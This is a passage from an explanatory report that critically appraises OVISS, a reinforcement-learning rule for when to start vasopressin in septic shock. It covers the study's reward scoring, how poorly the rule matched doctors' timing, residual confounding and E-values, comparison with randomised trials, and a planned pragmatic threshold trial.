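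The size of the gain is hard to interpret. The return combines survival with four measures of the patient's condition, such as blood pressure and norepinephrine dose. The estimated differences for these five components range from 25 to 35, and the overall difference is close to their average rather than their sum, so the components were presumably rescaled.

The choice of points also affects the results. According to *OVISS*, a critique on the intensive care review website The Bottom Line, the return includes one point for each hour survived and a 20-point penalty for death. On these two items alone, a patient who leaves intensive care after 24 hours scores the same as one who dies there after 44 hours. When the researchers gave the components equal weight, or used two-hour steps, the results were no longer statistically significant.

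Doctors again treated few patients as the rule recommends. Doctors and the rule both started vasopressin in 2,362 patients, but they chose the same hour for only 338 of them. The rule would have started the drug in 8,884 patients at the other hospitals, so doctors' timing seems to have matched it in about 4% of those cases. The Bottom Line adds that the study does not report how accurately it estimated the doctors' policy, and that the learning method did not penalize choosing actions absent from the data.

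### How strong a hidden cause would have to be

Kalimouttou and colleagues also compared patients by whether their treatment agreed with the rule. When it did, the adjusted odds of dying in hospital were 19% lower (odds ratio 0.81, 95% interval 0.73 to 0.91). The adjustment covers recorded differences between patients, but leaves out factors such as the source of the infection and how soon doctors brought it under control.

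The researchers calculated an E-value of 1.46, which means that a hidden cause could explain the whole association if it changed both the chance of treatment agreeing with the rule and the risk of death by that factor. By the same formula, a factor of about 1.27 would be enough to make the interval reach no effect. The source of the infection could plausibly have an influence of that size.

The researchers say the result was consistent when they added information about the hospitals and intensive care units. The figure they give is an odds ratio of 0.87 for the largest group of test hospitals, in Pennsylvania. Its interval, from 0.75 to 1.01, includes 1, which would mean no effect.

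Randomised trials give another reason for caution. *ABC'S of AI* reports that in trials of vasopressin and similar drugs, the relative risk of death was 0.95, with an interval from 0.87 to 1.04. At the death rate in the OVISS test hospitals, an odds ratio of 0.81 corresponds to a relative risk of roughly 0.85 to 0.88, around the most favourable end of the trials' interval. The trials did not test the learned timing, so the results may be compatible, but a benefit this large would be surprising.

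### Plans for use and a trial of simpler rules

Kalimouttou and colleagues used only existing records for OVISS, although the review *Transforming sepsis management* mistakenly describes it as a prospective study in working intensive care units. They say the rule would need randomised trials before it could be used at the bedside. HospiMedica's *AI Helps Optimize Therapy Selection and Dosing for Septic Shock* reports that the researchers plan to introduce the model in hospitals and later expand its use nationally. Neither this rule nor the AI Clinician appears to have controlled any patient's treatment so far.

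A separate randomised trial may show whether starting vasopressin earlier helps. *Protocol and Statistical Analysis Plan for the Vasopressin for Septic Shock Pragmatic* describes the trial, which compares two fixed thresholds for starting vasopressin at 13 hospitals in Utah and Idaho. Each hospital switches between recommending vasopressin at a norepinephrine-equivalent dose of 0.1 and at 0.4 micrograms per kilogram per minute. Doctors can depart from the recommendation. The main outcome is death within 28 days.

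The learned rule's median dose of 0.20 lies between the two thresholds. Fewer deaths under the lower threshold would support the rule's general tendency to start early, but showing that it picks the right hour for each patient would require a trial that assigns patients to the rule itself.
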